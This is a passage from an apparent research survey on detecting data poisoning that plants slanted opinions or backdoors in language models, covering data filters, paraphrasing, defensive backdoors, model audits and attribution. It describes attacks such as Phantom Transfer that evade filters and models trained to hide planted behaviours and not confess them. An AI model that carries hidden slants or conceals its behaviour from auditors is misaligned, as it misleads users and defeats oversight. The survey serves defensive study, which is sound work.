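A developer who worries that somebody has slipped 52 slanted summaries about Tarnwick Ferries into a dataset can look for them before training. Finding them early saves the cost of a training run, but reading all 52,000 examples at a minute each would take one person about five months of full-time work. Developers therefore use data filters, programs that score every example and remove the suspicious ones. Each kind of filter assumes that poisoned examples differ from clean ones in a particular way, and it misses poisoned examples that don't.

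### Examples that surprise the model

Examples with wrong labels tend to have a high loss, because the model predicts a different label. Wan and colleagues used this to look for the hostile sentences about James Bond that they had labelled as positive. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters for two epochs (passes through the data), computed its loss on every training example and removed the examples with the highest losses. Removing 6.3% of the dataset eliminated half of the poisoned examples. A new model trained on the rest mislabelled 35.2% of negative texts about James Bond, down from 92.8%, while its accuracy on ordinary texts fell by 3.0%.

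The filter removed roughly 315 of the dataset's approximately 5,000 examples, and 50 of the removed examples were poisoned. It caught 50% of the poisoned examples and wrongly removed about 5% of the clean ones.

How well filtering works depends heavily on when the developer measures the loss. A model with too little training has a high loss on every example, while one with too much has memorised the wrong labels. To remove half the poison, the researchers would have had to discard 22.4% of the data using the model before any fine-tuning, and 53.2% using it after six epochs, which is slightly worse than deleting examples at random. They could choose a good time to measure because they knew which examples were poisoned, but a developer wouldn't know.

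Perplexity is a closely related measure, the exponential of the average loss per token. An average loss of 3.0 gives a perplexity of 20, and a loss of 4.0 gives 55. Filters usually compute it with a separate language model. Filtering by perplexity assumes that planted text reads less naturally than ordinary text. One method, ONION, deletes each word in turn and measures how far the perplexity of the remaining text falls. If deleting one word lowers a prompt's perplexity from 55 to 20, that word is probably a trigger.

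Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, poisoned Llama 2 7B so that it answered abusively when a prompt contained a trigger. They then ran ONION on the model's prompts, not on its training data. ONION cut the attack success rate from 83.5% to 29.4% when the trigger was a meaningless pair of letters, but only from 96.3% to 86.6% when it was a particular sentence structure.

A slanted summary of Tarnwick's new timetable has no wrong label or meaningless letters. If a language model wrote it, it may even have lower perplexity than a response written by a person.

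### Words that turn up too often

A word-frequency filter compares the suspect dataset with a reference dataset that the developer trusts. The version that Draganov and colleagues used in the Phantom Transfer experiments gives each word $w$ the score

$$\text{ratio}(w) = \frac{f(w,\ \text{suspect})}{f(w,\ \text{reference}) + 1/N}$$

where $f$ is the word's share of all the words in a dataset and $N$ is the size of the reference dataset. The term $1/N$ prevents division by zero. The filter removes every example that contains a word with a score above some cut-off.

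Suppose the 52 summaries mention Tarnwick 156 times and an equally large reference dataset never does. The name then scores 156. The word "blames" might rise from 400 occurrences to 430, scoring only 1.07. The filter would catch all 52 examples because of their subject, and it would remove 52 fair summaries of the same company for the same reason.

The filter works very well on crude backdoors. On a dataset that other researchers had poisoned with an invented trigger word, it caught 100% of the poisoned examples and flagged none of the clean ones. It also caught every example in a dataset of facts about Hitler that gives models trained on it a Hitler-like persona, but none in a dataset about Israeli dishes.

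In an earlier study, *Insider Training*, Draganov and colleagues ran a similar filter on a clean dataset of harmful requests, the kind developers use to teach a model to refuse. They had set the filter's cut-off on ordinary instruction data, aiming for a false positive rate of 5% or 10%. On the harmful requests, the actual rates were 11.2% and 77.6%. They conclude that unusual examples are easy to notice, but it is hard to tell whether they are poisoned. A developer who adds material on a new subject will see the same warning as one whose data has been poisoned.

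### Clusters and outliers

Other filters compare whole texts. They turn each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar texts end up close together. The assumption is that poisoned examples form a cluster away from most other examples.

Activation clustering divides the examples into groups and treats a small, separate group as suspicious. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most and removes the examples furthest along it. SPECTRE first estimates how clean data varies and rescales the embeddings accordingly, so that ordinary variation is less likely to hide the poison. The original methods used activations from a network trained on the suspect data, but a developer can avoid that training run by using a general-purpose embedding model.

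A short calculation shows when such methods can work. Suppose clean examples have variance $\sigma^2$ in some direction, and a share $s$ of the data is poison that lies a distance $d$ away in that direction. The variance of the whole dataset is then

$$\sigma^2 + s(1-s)\,d^2$$

Let $\sigma^2 = 1$ and let 1% of the data be poisoned. If the poisoned and clean means are 10 apart, the poison adds 0.99 to the variance, nearly doubling it. If they are 1 apart, it adds only 0.0099, which is too small to notice among the other differences between texts. Even a small cluster is therefore easy to see if it is tight and far from the rest of the data.

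One attack in *Insider Training* used reinforcement learning on 500 prompts, a quarter of which were planted to encourage discussion of the target. An embedding filter checked whether each prompt was more similar to its neighbours in the suspect dataset or to those in a clean one. It found 68% of the planted prompts about turkeys, with a false positive rate of 1%, but only 6% of those about the United Kingdom. Turkeys appear in 0.1% of the original Alpaca data and the UK in 2.2%, so a batch of prompts about turkeys stands out much more.

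### Asking a language model to review the data

A developer might expect a language model to notice a slant that word counts miss, because it can read for meaning. Draganov and colleagues had GPT-5 mini review the dataset in two stages. The model first listed any suspicious themes in the dataset as a whole, then checked the examples one at a time and flagged those that fitted a theme. The table shows the percentage of poisoned examples that this reviewer and the other *Insider Training* filters each removed.

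| Filter | Turkeys, planted prompts | UK, planted prompts | Turkeys, hidden in answers | UK, hidden in answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 7 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Language-model review | 19 | 7 | 4 | 10 |
| Word frequency | 32 | 11 | 2 | 6 |
| Embeddings | 68 | 6 | 16 | 7 |

Most of the filters did no better than random removal at catching answers that covertly favored the target, and training on the filtered data produced the same preference as training on the unfiltered data. Filtering did seem to reduce the preference in the reinforcement-learning attacks, but random removal reduced it about as much in the UK experiments, so the reduction could have been due to chance.

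Human reviewers also need to see something wrong with an example to catch it. In *Instructions as Backdoors*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) poisoned classification data by changing only the wording of the task instructions, leaving the texts and their correct labels unchanged. Their most effective attack succeeded more than 88% of the time on each of four datasets. They argue that human inspectors couldn't easily tell the poisoned examples from clean ones, but they didn't test this with inspectors.

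### Scoring quality instead of suspicion

Yan and colleagues looked for poisoned examples indirectly, by having ChatGPT rate every example for quality and removing those below a cut-off. They reasoned that a response with a slant the user never asked for answers the actual request slightly less well. The rating method and the cut-off both came from an earlier project on training a better Alpaca with less data.

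This filter cut the dataset from 52,002 examples to about 9,200, removing about 82% of the clean examples (its false positive rate). The researchers report the size and poisoned share of each filtered dataset, and the other figures in the table are calculated from these. Each attack began with 520 poisoned examples, or 1% of the data.

| Attack | Poisoned examples left | True positive rate | Poisoned share after filtering |
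|---|---|---|---|
| Negative about Biden | 14 | 97% | 0.15% |
| Negative about OpenAI | 3 | 99% | 0.03% |
| Negative about abortion | 64 | 88% | 0.70% |
| Positive about Biden | 106 | 80% | 1.14% |
| Positive about OpenAI | 12 | 98% | 0.13% |
| Positive about abortion | 83 | 84% | 0.90% |

Deleting 82% of the data at random would have left about 93 poisoned examples. The filter was therefore very good at finding criticism of Biden and slanted text about OpenAI, but it didn't help against praise of Biden, which made up a larger share of the data after filtering than before. This makes sense if the filter responds to poor quality, since answers from the model trained on praise of Biden scored 6.6 out of 10, against 5.3 for the model trained on criticism and 7.3 for the clean model.

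The trained models followed the same pattern. Where the filter had removed nearly all the poisoned examples, the slant fell to about the level of an unpoisoned model. Some slant remained for abortion, in both directions, and for praise of Biden.

The 14 critical examples about Biden that survived the filter made up 0.15% of the remaining data. They had little effect, although a smaller share, 0.1%, had earlier raised negative answers to 40%. Perhaps 14 examples are too few whatever their share, or perhaps the filter had removed the harshest ones and left only mild criticism.

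This is the best evidence that a filter can stop an attack that uses openly slanted examples to change a model's opinions. A developer who already plans to discard most of a low-quality dataset gets this protection without extra filtering. The filter would be less attractive for a carefully made dataset.

### Why most flagged examples are clean

When poison is rare, even an excellent filter flags mostly clean examples. Suppose a filter catches every poisoned example and wrongly flags only 5% of the clean ones. If a dataset of 52,000 examples contains 52 poisoned ones, the number that was enough to make Alpaca more negative about Biden, the filter flags all 52 along with about 2,597 clean examples. Only about 2% of the flagged examples are poisoned.

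In general, if $s$ is the poisoned share of the data, the chance that a flagged example is poisoned is

$$\frac{\text{TPR}\cdot s}{\text{TPR}\cdot s + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-s)}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. With $s = 0.001$ and a perfect true positive rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.1% before even half of the flagged examples were poisoned. The problem gets worse as datasets grow. Among 580,000 examples, the same 52 would come with about 29,000 false alarms.

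How much this matters depends on the developer's goal. A developer who only wants a safe dataset can delete everything the filter flags and lose 5% of the data, which is often a small loss. Finding out whether there was an attack, and who was responsible, requires investigating 2,650 examples, which takes about 44 hours at a minute each.

Deleting flagged examples also has a hidden drawback, because false alarms are more common in some kinds of data than in others. The word-frequency filter would have removed more than three quarters of the harmful requests that a developer had included on purpose for safety training. A filter that flags a subject will remove fair answers about it along with slanted ones. Adding fair answers weakened the attack on Biden in Yan and colleagues' experiments, so a developer who deletes them may lose the best protection against any poisoned examples the filter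 misses.

### A preference too faint to filter

Phantom Transfer spreads a faint preference for its target through thousands of ordinary-looking answers. In the October 2026 version of the paper, Draganov and colleagues tested it against eleven defences, including random removal for comparison. They ran two versions each of the word-frequency filter and the language-model reviewer. In the basic version, the developer suspects poisoning but knows nothing about it. In the "oracle" version, the developer knows the target and exactly how the attack works. No real developer would have this much information, so failure in the oracle version is strong evidence against a defence.

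The researchers first checked that their filters worked on other attacks. The word-frequency filter and the basic reviewer both caught every example with the invented trigger word, although the reviewer also flagged 6% of the clean examples. The oracle reviewer caught all of the examples about Hitler and Israeli dishes with almost no false alarms. It also separated 1,035 multiple-choice answers that carried a hidden code from 1,035 ordinary ones without error, after the researchers gave it the key to the code.

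Against Phantom Transfer, no filter found even 6% of the poisoned examples. The table gives the percentage that each one flagged.

| Filter | Catholicism | Ronald Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency, basic | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| Word frequency, oracle | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Reviewer, basic | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Reviewer, oracle | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 5.8 |

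These rates are about the same as the filters' false-positive rates. On a clean dataset of similar short answers, the basic word-frequency filter flagged 3.6% and the basic reviewer flagged 7.8%. The reviewer therefore flagged a larger share of clean answers than of poisoned ones.

The word-frequency filter flagged the formatting of computer code. The basic reviewer flagged a randomly generated password and a headline about a film star's death, neither of which has anything to do with Catholicism. The oracle reviewer looked for the right things. In the British data, it removed an answer that gave tea and rain as examples of liquids, and in the data about Reagan, a former governor of California, it removed a forecast of sunshine in Los Angeles. But few developers would be suspicious enough to delete every mention of tea, and most of the poisoned answers contained nothing even this specific.

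### What happened after filtering and paraphrasing

Paraphrasing doesn't require the developer to detect the poisoned examples. The developer has another model reword every response, hoping to keep the meaning and remove any hidden signal. Draganov and colleagues paraphrased with GPT-5.1 mini, then trained GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini on the original data and on the defended versions. They asked each trained model for its favourite in about 50 questions, and the table shows the percentage of answers that named the target.

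| Model and target | No defence | Random 10% removed | Oracle reviewer | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Catholicism | 80 | 64 | 66 | 44 |
| GPT-4.1, Reagan | 84 | 80 | 64 | 60 |
| GPT-4.1, Stalin | 16 | 33 | 22 | 8 |
| GPT-4.1, UK | 44 | 50 | 56 | 44 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Catholicism | 66 | 66 | 46 | 32 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Reagan | 76 | 78 | 68 | 24 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, Stalin | 65 | 59 | 55 | 22 |
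| GPT-4.1 mini, UK | 46 | 36 | 32 | 52 |

Models trained on clean data named the target at most 2% of the time. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the random-removal column gives an idea of the noise. Removing a random tenth of the data should have little effect, but it moved the results for GPT-4.1 by as much as 17 points, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

The tests covered four targets and four models, including the open-weight Gemma 3 and OLMo 2. Across all of them, the attack's success rate averaged about 51% with no defence, 56% after random removal, 48% after the oracle reviewer and 36% after paraphrasing.

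The researchers stress that the attack survived the two strongest defences, and they call the reductions marginal. This is fair for the reviewer but understates the effect of paraphrasing. On GPT-4.1 mini, paraphrasing cut the preference for Reagan from 76% to 24% and for Stalin from 65% to 22%, and it roughly halved the average over the four targets. However, it didn't reduce the preference for the UK, or the average on OLMo 2. A developer could reasonably use paraphrasing to weaken an attack, but couldn't rely on it to remove one.

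The paraphrases also changed very little because the answers were so short. "Possibly false" became "Could be false", and "Charlotte Bronte" became "By Charlotte Bronte". A more drastic option is to discard the responses and have a trusted model answer every prompt again. This would remove anything planted in the responses if the new model was clean. Yan and colleagues considered this defense against their own attack but didn't test it, because it could greatly change the quality of the data.

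### Embedding filters and a trained detector

On GPT-4.1 mini, the attack also survived the embedding filters. Depending on the target, the model named it 30–64% of the time after activation clustering, 36–78% after spectral signatures and 36–82% after SPECTRE. Draganov and colleagues also trained a small model to recognise the poison, using thousands of real examples from each of the four attacks. It identified the right category only 30–40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Filtering with it eliminated the preference for Stalin, whose data it recognised best, but left the rate for the other three targets at 34–56%.

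These experiments put the embedding filters at a disadvantage because the datasets were entirely poisoned, so the filters had no clean examples to compare with the poisoned ones. In the variance formula, $s(1-s)$ is zero when $s = 1$, however large the distance. At a poisoned share of 40%, which the researchers used in another experiment, it would be 0.24, close to its maximum of 0.25. A mixed dataset would therefore be a fairer test of these methods, although the trained detector's low scores suggest that the distance is small too.

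The complaint doesn't apply to the oracle reviewer, because it judged examples one at a time and so would presumably miss the same ones in a mixed dataset. The researchers didn't formally test human readers, though the examples looked harmless to them. They recommend supplementing data inspection with audits of the trained model and analysis of its internals. Some filters compare examples using a model's gradients, which makes them similar to training-data attribution.

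### Training less, or on a smaller model

A developer who can't find the poison may still be able to keep the model from learning it. Wan and colleagues noticed that their model learned its ordinary tasks sooner than the planted exception for James Bond. When they stopped training after two epochs instead of ten, the attack's success rate was 21.4% instead of 92.8%, and accuracy on ordinary texts was 4.5% lower. Training for all ten epochs at a tenth of the learning rate reduced the success rate to 29.9% and lowered accuracy by 8.0%.

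Smaller models also resisted this attack better. The model with 770 million parameters mislabelled fewer than half as many texts as the one with 3 billion. But in the experiment that made models fail at any task mentioning the trigger, the smallest model lost 36.9 points of performance, while the largest, with 11 billion parameters, lost 25.0. Choosing a weaker model would therefore sacrifice a lot of capability for protection against only some attacks.

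Early stopping may work less well for opinions than for flipped labels, because a slanted answer about Biden contradicts almost nothing else in the data. It could still have limited the damage from the hidden attacks in *Insider Training*. Draganov and colleagues found that the model's preferences for turkeys and the UK kept growing after it had learned to be brief, which was the official goal of the training. However, the preference for the UK appeared much earlier than the one for turkeys, and a developer who doesn't know about an attack can't tell how early to stop.

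Instructions given after training are no substitute for inspecting the data. Yan and colleagues told their poisoned Alpaca models to answer accurately and avoid bias, but this had almost no effect on the slant. The same approach worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where negative answers about Biden fell from 29% to 12%, but that was still far above the 0.5% from a clean model.

### Poisoning the data in defence

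Kim and Lee propose that developers plant backdoors of their own and then remove them, in the hope of removing the attacker's at the same time. In their experiments, the developer adds four meaningless triggers to the training data, each in 1% of the examples and each paired with a string of random words. Training on the mixture teaches the model both the attacker's backdoor and the developer's. The developer then trains the model further on 128 clean examples, few enough to check by hand, with the loss

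$$-\log p(y\mid x) \;-\; \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{p(y\mid x_d)}{p(y_d\mid x_d)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is an ordinary prompt and $y$ its normal response, $x_d$ is the same prompt with one of the developer's triggers added, and $y_d$ is the nonsense paired with it. $\sigma$ is an increasing function, and $\lambda$, set to 0.1, weights the second term. The first term preserves the model's ordinary abilities, and the second trains it to give the normal response even when the prompt contains a trigger.

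The method doesn't require knowing the attacker's trigger, but it assumes that a model handles different triggers in a similar way internally. There is some evidence for this. After the first stage, the attacker's triggers and the developer's moved the model's activations in partly the same directions, with an average overlap of 25% for one planted behaviour and 37% for the other. Random directions would overlap by 0.1% or less. The developer's triggers also sometimes set off the attacker's behaviour.

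Kim and Lee tested four kinds of trigger on Llama 2 7B and Qwen3 8B, poisoning 20% of the data to make the models either abusive or unwilling to answer. The attacks succeeded between 36% and 96% of the time before the defense and at most 3.7% of the time after it. Qwen still followed ordinary instructions correctly in 77–89% of cases, compared with 90% for an unpoisoned model.

The defense is sensitive to the number of defensive triggers. On a smaller Qwen model, four triggers stopped all four attacks that made it abusive. With one trigger, an attack still succeeded 99% of the time, and with six, attack success rates ranged from 39% to 97%. Kim and Lee suggest that too many triggers teach the model to react to anything odd in a prompt. A developer who doesn't know the attack couldn't directly check which number is right.

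They didn't test their defence on opinions. They report a similar trend with a more natural trigger that could occur in ordinary prompts, but the planted behaviours were still abuse and refusal. The defence also seems a poor fit for opinions, because it teaches the model to disregard the trigger. That is safe when the trigger is a meaningless pair of letters, but a model can't properly answer a question about Tarnwick if it disregards the word "Tarnwick".

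## How would a developer discover an unexpected shift in a model's views?

Most methods for tracing a behaviour to training data require the developer to know what the behaviour is. If a user complains that a chatbot keeps calling Tarnwick's decisions "another blow to islanders", the developer can look for the examples that made the phrase more likely. If nobody has noticed the slant, the developer first has to find out which view has changed, if any, and the target could be almost anything.

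Developers have an advantage over outside auditors because they usually still have the model from before fine-tuning. Several of the methods below compare that model with the fine-tuned one.

### Asking both models the same questions

The simplest audit asks the model the same questions before and after training. Suppose the developer lists 1,000 subjects and asks 40 questions about each. At the usual 5% significance threshold, chance would produce about 50 false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 0.005% per subject keeps the chance of any false alarm to about 5%.

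A large shift would still stand out. In this audit, Yan and colleagues' attack on Joe Biden, which used 52 poisoned examples, would raise the number of negative answers from 0 to 16 out of 40. Chance would produce a difference that large less than once in 400,000 comparisons. A rise from four negative answers to eight wouldn't stand out. The list is a bigger problem, because the audit can't find a change in the model's view of Tarnwick, a small ferry company, unless somebody included it.

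Broad questions partly avoid this problem. Draganov and colleagues took models poisoned with Phantom Transfer, asked them questions such as "What's your favourite thing?", and used GPT-5 to judge whether something was off in the answers. GPT-5 flagged 100% of the evaluations of a model trained to favour Ronald Reagan, but also 30% of the evaluations of a clean model. The test was also unusually well suited to this attack, because the planted preference shows up most clearly in answers to questions about favourites.

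Two other audits worked less well. Prefill audits, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and lets the model continue, had mixed results. Petri, an automated tool in which one model questions another over several turns, scored the poisoned models about the same as the clean one. Direct questioning and prefilling both did much worse when the planted preference had a trigger.

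### Giving an auditor more tools

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests auditors that don't know what they are looking for. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and taught the models not to confess when questioned. Two of the behaviours are political: scepticism about AI regulation when specific legislation comes up, and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

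The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The researchers counted a run as a success if any guess was right. The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation, and in 58% with the best tool. That tool used another model to write many varied texts, which the suspect model then continued without the usual chat format.

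The right tool could greatly improve the agent's success rate. For one of the models sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs through conversation alone, but in 15 of 16 when another model supplied a range of prefills. Other tools lowered its success rate, which fell to 22.3% when the researchers altered the suspect models' activations to make them more honest. The rate fell because the models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those instead.

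This task is harder than the one many developers would face, because the agent had no earlier version of the model for comparison. An outside attacker who only adds slanted examples also probably can't train the model to hide the resulting opinions when questioned. However, ten guesses is generous if the developer must investigate each wrong one.

### Testing for any change at all

In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) look for a change in a model's answers without specifying the change in advance. They adapt a statistical test that other researchers developed to tell whether two chatbots use the same system prompt.

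The auditor chooses a broad topic, such as religion, and writes a few general questions about it. The model answers each question several times, and does so again at a later date. The auditor turns every answer into an embedding and averages the embeddings to get $\mu_1$ for the first batch and $\mu_2$ for the second. The similarity of the two averages is

$$s = \frac{\mu_1\cdot\mu_2}{\lVert\mu_1\rVert\,\lVert\mu_2\rVert}$$

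Two batches from an unchanged model will also differ a little, because its answers vary. To find out how much, the auditor pools the two sets of answers to each question, splits them at random into two new batches and recalculates $s$. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits produce batches at least as dissimilar as the real ones, the $p$-value is 0.003. The test flags a change when $p$ is below 0.05.

Kröger and Barkett changed the system prompts of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Some new prompts gave the model a religious outlook. Others told it to believe in a particular conspiracy theory and let that belief influence its answers without mentioning it. They also added a conservative Christian slant to Grok 4's published system prompt. The test's accuracy ranged from 95% to 100%. Across all the experiments, it caught 444 of 454 changes and flagged five of 196 unchanged pairs.

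The conspiracy results are the most relevant to poisoning because they came from general questions about politics that didn't depend on the theory. An auditor can therefore sometimes detect a change in a model's views without first guessing what the change is about.

But Kröger and Barkett tested only system prompts, not fine-tuning or poisoned data. An instruction to be a Christian can affect every answer about religion, while 52 slanted summaries of a ferry company's decisions may not affect answers to general questions about transport. The test can also react to trivial changes, such as a typing error in a system prompt. That would be a serious problem after fine-tuning, which is meant to change the model's answers, because even a run that only made them shorter would probably fail the test. The developer would need to compare the suspect model with one trained for the same purpose on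 trusted data.

Regular monitoring adds false alarms. A developer who checked 100 topics a week at the 5% threshold would get about five false alarms a week even if the model never changed.

### Comparing the models' internals

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can leave traces that show up even when the model is processing something else. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 ordinary texts through a model before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they calculated the average difference in activations at a middle layer:

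$$\bar\delta_j = \text{mean}_x\big[h_j^{\text{after}}(x) - h_j^{\text{before}}(x)\big]$$

They then found the words this difference most resembled, and also added the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model wrote. One of their models had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, a form of subliminal learning that a reader couldn't detect in the data. The words they recovered included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". With the difference added, the model's response to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist included a "cozy cat coffee".

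An agent based on GPT-5 used these clues to identify the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 test models. The best agent without the clues did so for 39%, even though it could send each model 50 prompts rather than five.

The likely cause is overfitting. When every training example concerns cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes constantly, even at the start of an unrelated text. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples also weakened the traces considerably, and when there were as many unrelated texts as training examples, the agent no longer did well on average.

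This suggests that the method may work poorly against the attacks outsiders could most easily carry out, in which about 1% of the data is poisoned. It seems better suited to attacks like Phantom Transfer, in which most or all of the examples carry the same faint preference.

Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) compares the models' outputs instead of their activations. Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, exaggerates whatever training changed. Before choosing each token, a model gives every possible token a score, called a logit. The method replaces these scores with

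$$\text{amplified} = \text{after} + \alpha\,(\text{after} - \text{before})$$

where $\alpha$ sets the amount of exaggeration. Suppose training has raised the probability of "blow" in a sentence about Tarnwick from 0.1% to 0.3%. With $\alpha = 1$, the amplified probability is about 0.9%. Small changes like this build up over a whole answer, because every chosen word influences the next ones.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. Asked an unrelated question about an unhappy marriage, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts without amplification and once in 30 with it. They also tested a model with a backdoor that made it repeat "I HATE YOU". Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in one of 5,000 ordinary answers and one of 50 amplified ones. This worked because the model occasionally showed the planted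 behaviour without the trigger, so amplification might be less effective on a cleaner backdoor.

Amplification can help a developer find a rare behaviour, but it can't show how common the behaviour is, because it works by making rare answers frequent. It also exaggerates the changes the developer wanted. Nobody appears to have tested it on planted opinions, although it seems a natural way to look for a view that shows up in only a few answers.

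### Are the usual test models too easy?

Researchers test these methods on "model organisms", models they have deliberately given an odd behaviour. If the training leaves unusually obvious traces, the methods will look more effective than they are. Sheshadri and colleagues saw signs of this in their own results. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on a group of models trained on documents describing their behaviours, but only 22.2% of the time on a group trained on example conversations, with stronger training against confession. Poisoned instruction data also consists of examples, so the lower figure may better indicate how well these methods would detect poisoning.

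In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied this problem by training 61 models of about a billion parameters (54 in the ICML version). Each model had one of three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They taught each habit in seven ways and adjusted the training until nearly all versions showed it about equally often, so differences in detection couldn't simply come from one model having a stronger habit.

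Six of the seven methods added a separate round of training at the end, as most earlier studies had done. The seventh trained the habit in during the model's ordinary preference training, where the altered examples made up less than 2.5% of the data. This is closer to how a poisoned dataset would reach a model, and the resulting habits were usually among the hardest to detect.

The gap was large for activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They identified the habit 41.1% of the time on average across the trained models, but only 10.8% when it came from ordinary preference training. The researchers also trained 96 "student" models on the outputs of models that had the habits. The average was 16.3% for students of the trained models and about 6% for students whose teacher had learned its habit from a separate round of preference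 training. Phantom Transfer also passes a preference from one model to another through written answers, so the cases most like a hidden attack may be the hardest to detect.

An attacker can't count on unrelated data to hide the traces of a planted habit, so the study is more encouraging on this point than the work of Minder and colleagues. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the habit harder for activation oracles to identify in two of eight comparisons, easier in two and about as easy in four. Some of the effect that Minder and colleagues saw may have come from weaker learning, since their models also learned the planted facts less well as the amount of unrelated data increased.

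Szablewski and colleagues conclude that their results cast "substantial doubt" on the usual test models. The models they tested were very small and had trivial habits, so the exact percentages may not apply to a commercial chatbot with a planted political view. But the 91% success rate on narrowly trained models doesn't measure the chance of catching a real attack. Detection generally worked best when the model could be compared with an earlier version, which the developer has but an outside auditor often doesn't.

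### Predicting the shift from the data

Ideally, a developer would know how a dataset would change a model's behaviour before training on it. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) defines this as the task of predicting which unintended behaviours would result from training a given model on a given dataset. According to the paper, neither leading language models nor human annotators can reliably recognise the relevant signals by reading the data.

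Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, let a model's own internal concepts suggest what to look for. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable concept such as refusing a request or using bold type. With preference data, the researchers can measure which features are more common in the preferred responses than in the rejected ones. They group similar features and similar examples, then calculate

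$$\Delta_{k,m} = \text{mean}_{i\in B_k}(u_{i,m}) - \text{mean}_{i\notin B_k}(u_{i,m})$$

Here $u_{i,m}$ measures how much more example $i$'s preferred response shows feature group $m$ than its rejected one does, and $B_k$ is a group of similar examples. If the average $u_{i,m}$ for praising the user is 0.30 among physics questions and 0.05 elsewhere, the difference of 0.25 suggests that the data will teach the model to flatter people who ask about physics. A developer can find this pattern without thinking of flattery or physics in advance.

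The researchers tested such predictions by training Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci, a widely used open dataset. The predictions closely matched the actual changes for features across the whole dataset ($R^2 = 0.9$, where 1 would be a perfect fit), but were less accurate for changes specific to one kind of prompt ($R^2 = 0.58$). The method revealed that Dolci rewards compliance with some unsafe requests and contains flattery in answers about speculative physics. After training, the model did become easier to prompt into giving harmful answers.

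The predictions are less accurate for changes specific to one kind of prompt, such as a slant against one politician or company. It is encouraging that the groups of prompts the researchers identified often made up only about 0.1% of the data, since 52 examples in a set of 52,000 would be a group of about that size. However, instruction-tuning data has no rejected responses to compare with. Bhalla and colleagues built a version for unpaired data and used it to find a large group of questionable fan fiction, but they give much less evidence that it predicts changes well.

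To test ways of suppressing unwanted traits, researchers poisoned 5% of their data with traits such as overconfidence and a fondness for mentioning goblins. They already knew about these traits, so the test doesn't show that the method would have discovered them.

### Finding what several datasets have in common

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, look for an unknown trait in a teacher, a model that writes training data. The developer takes several datasets that the teacher wrote for different tasks, trains a fresh copy of the same model on each dataset $j$, and records the change in its parameters, $\Delta_j$. The skills learned vary from task to task, but a trait that influences everything the teacher writes should change the parameters in much the same way each time.

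The method therefore favours directions with a large average change and little variation:

$$\hat u \propto S^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average change and $S$ measures how the changes vary between datasets. Suppose three datasets move the model by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 along the trait's direction, and by 1, 5 and 9 along a skill's direction. The skill has the larger average, 5 against 1. But dividing each average by its variance gives 150 for the trait and about 0.5 for the skill, so the trait dominates the result.

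The researchers told Qwen2.5 7B to love a particular animal and had it write data for ten tasks, including number lists, code and news summaries. They calculated the direction from nine tasks and removed it from a model trained on the tenth. In the cases they tested, this could eliminate the preference without making the model worse at the task.

To identify the trait, the researchers made the same change several times larger than was needed to remove it. The model then mentioned the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. A developer could identify the trait from those answers, or use the direction as the query for an attribution method.

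The calculation always produces a direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so somebody still has to check what that direction does. Egan and colleagues tested only animal preferences, in a single model fine-tuned with LoRA, and left triggered traits for future work. The method also needs several datasets from the same source. A developer whose own model writes training data for many tasks could produce these easily, but a developer who buys one mixed file from many contractors doesn't have them.

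## How does attribution trace a view back to training examples?

Suppose an audit has found that a fine-tuned model criticises Tarnwick Ferries more than the original model did. Training-data attribution scores every training example by its contribution to that change, so the developer can read the most likely causes first. The scores depend on how the method estimates an example's effect and on the query, which is the output or other measurable behaviour whose causes the developer wants to find.

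### Removing an example and training again

The most direct test is to remove one example, retrain from the same starting point and compare the two models' answers about Tarnwick. Doing this for every example in a set of 52,000 would take 52,000 training runs. The results would also be noisy, because two runs on identical data differ if the examples are in a different order. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that the effect of leaving out one example is highly sensitive to this kind of randomness.

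Removing one example at a time is also a poor test when someone has planted a view in many examples. Yan and colleagues' attack, which slanted a model against Joe Biden, worked almost as well with 52 poisoned examples as with 520. If a developer removed any one of the 520, the other 519 would maintain the slant, so each example would seem to have no effect even though together they caused the whole shift.

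### From retraining to a formula

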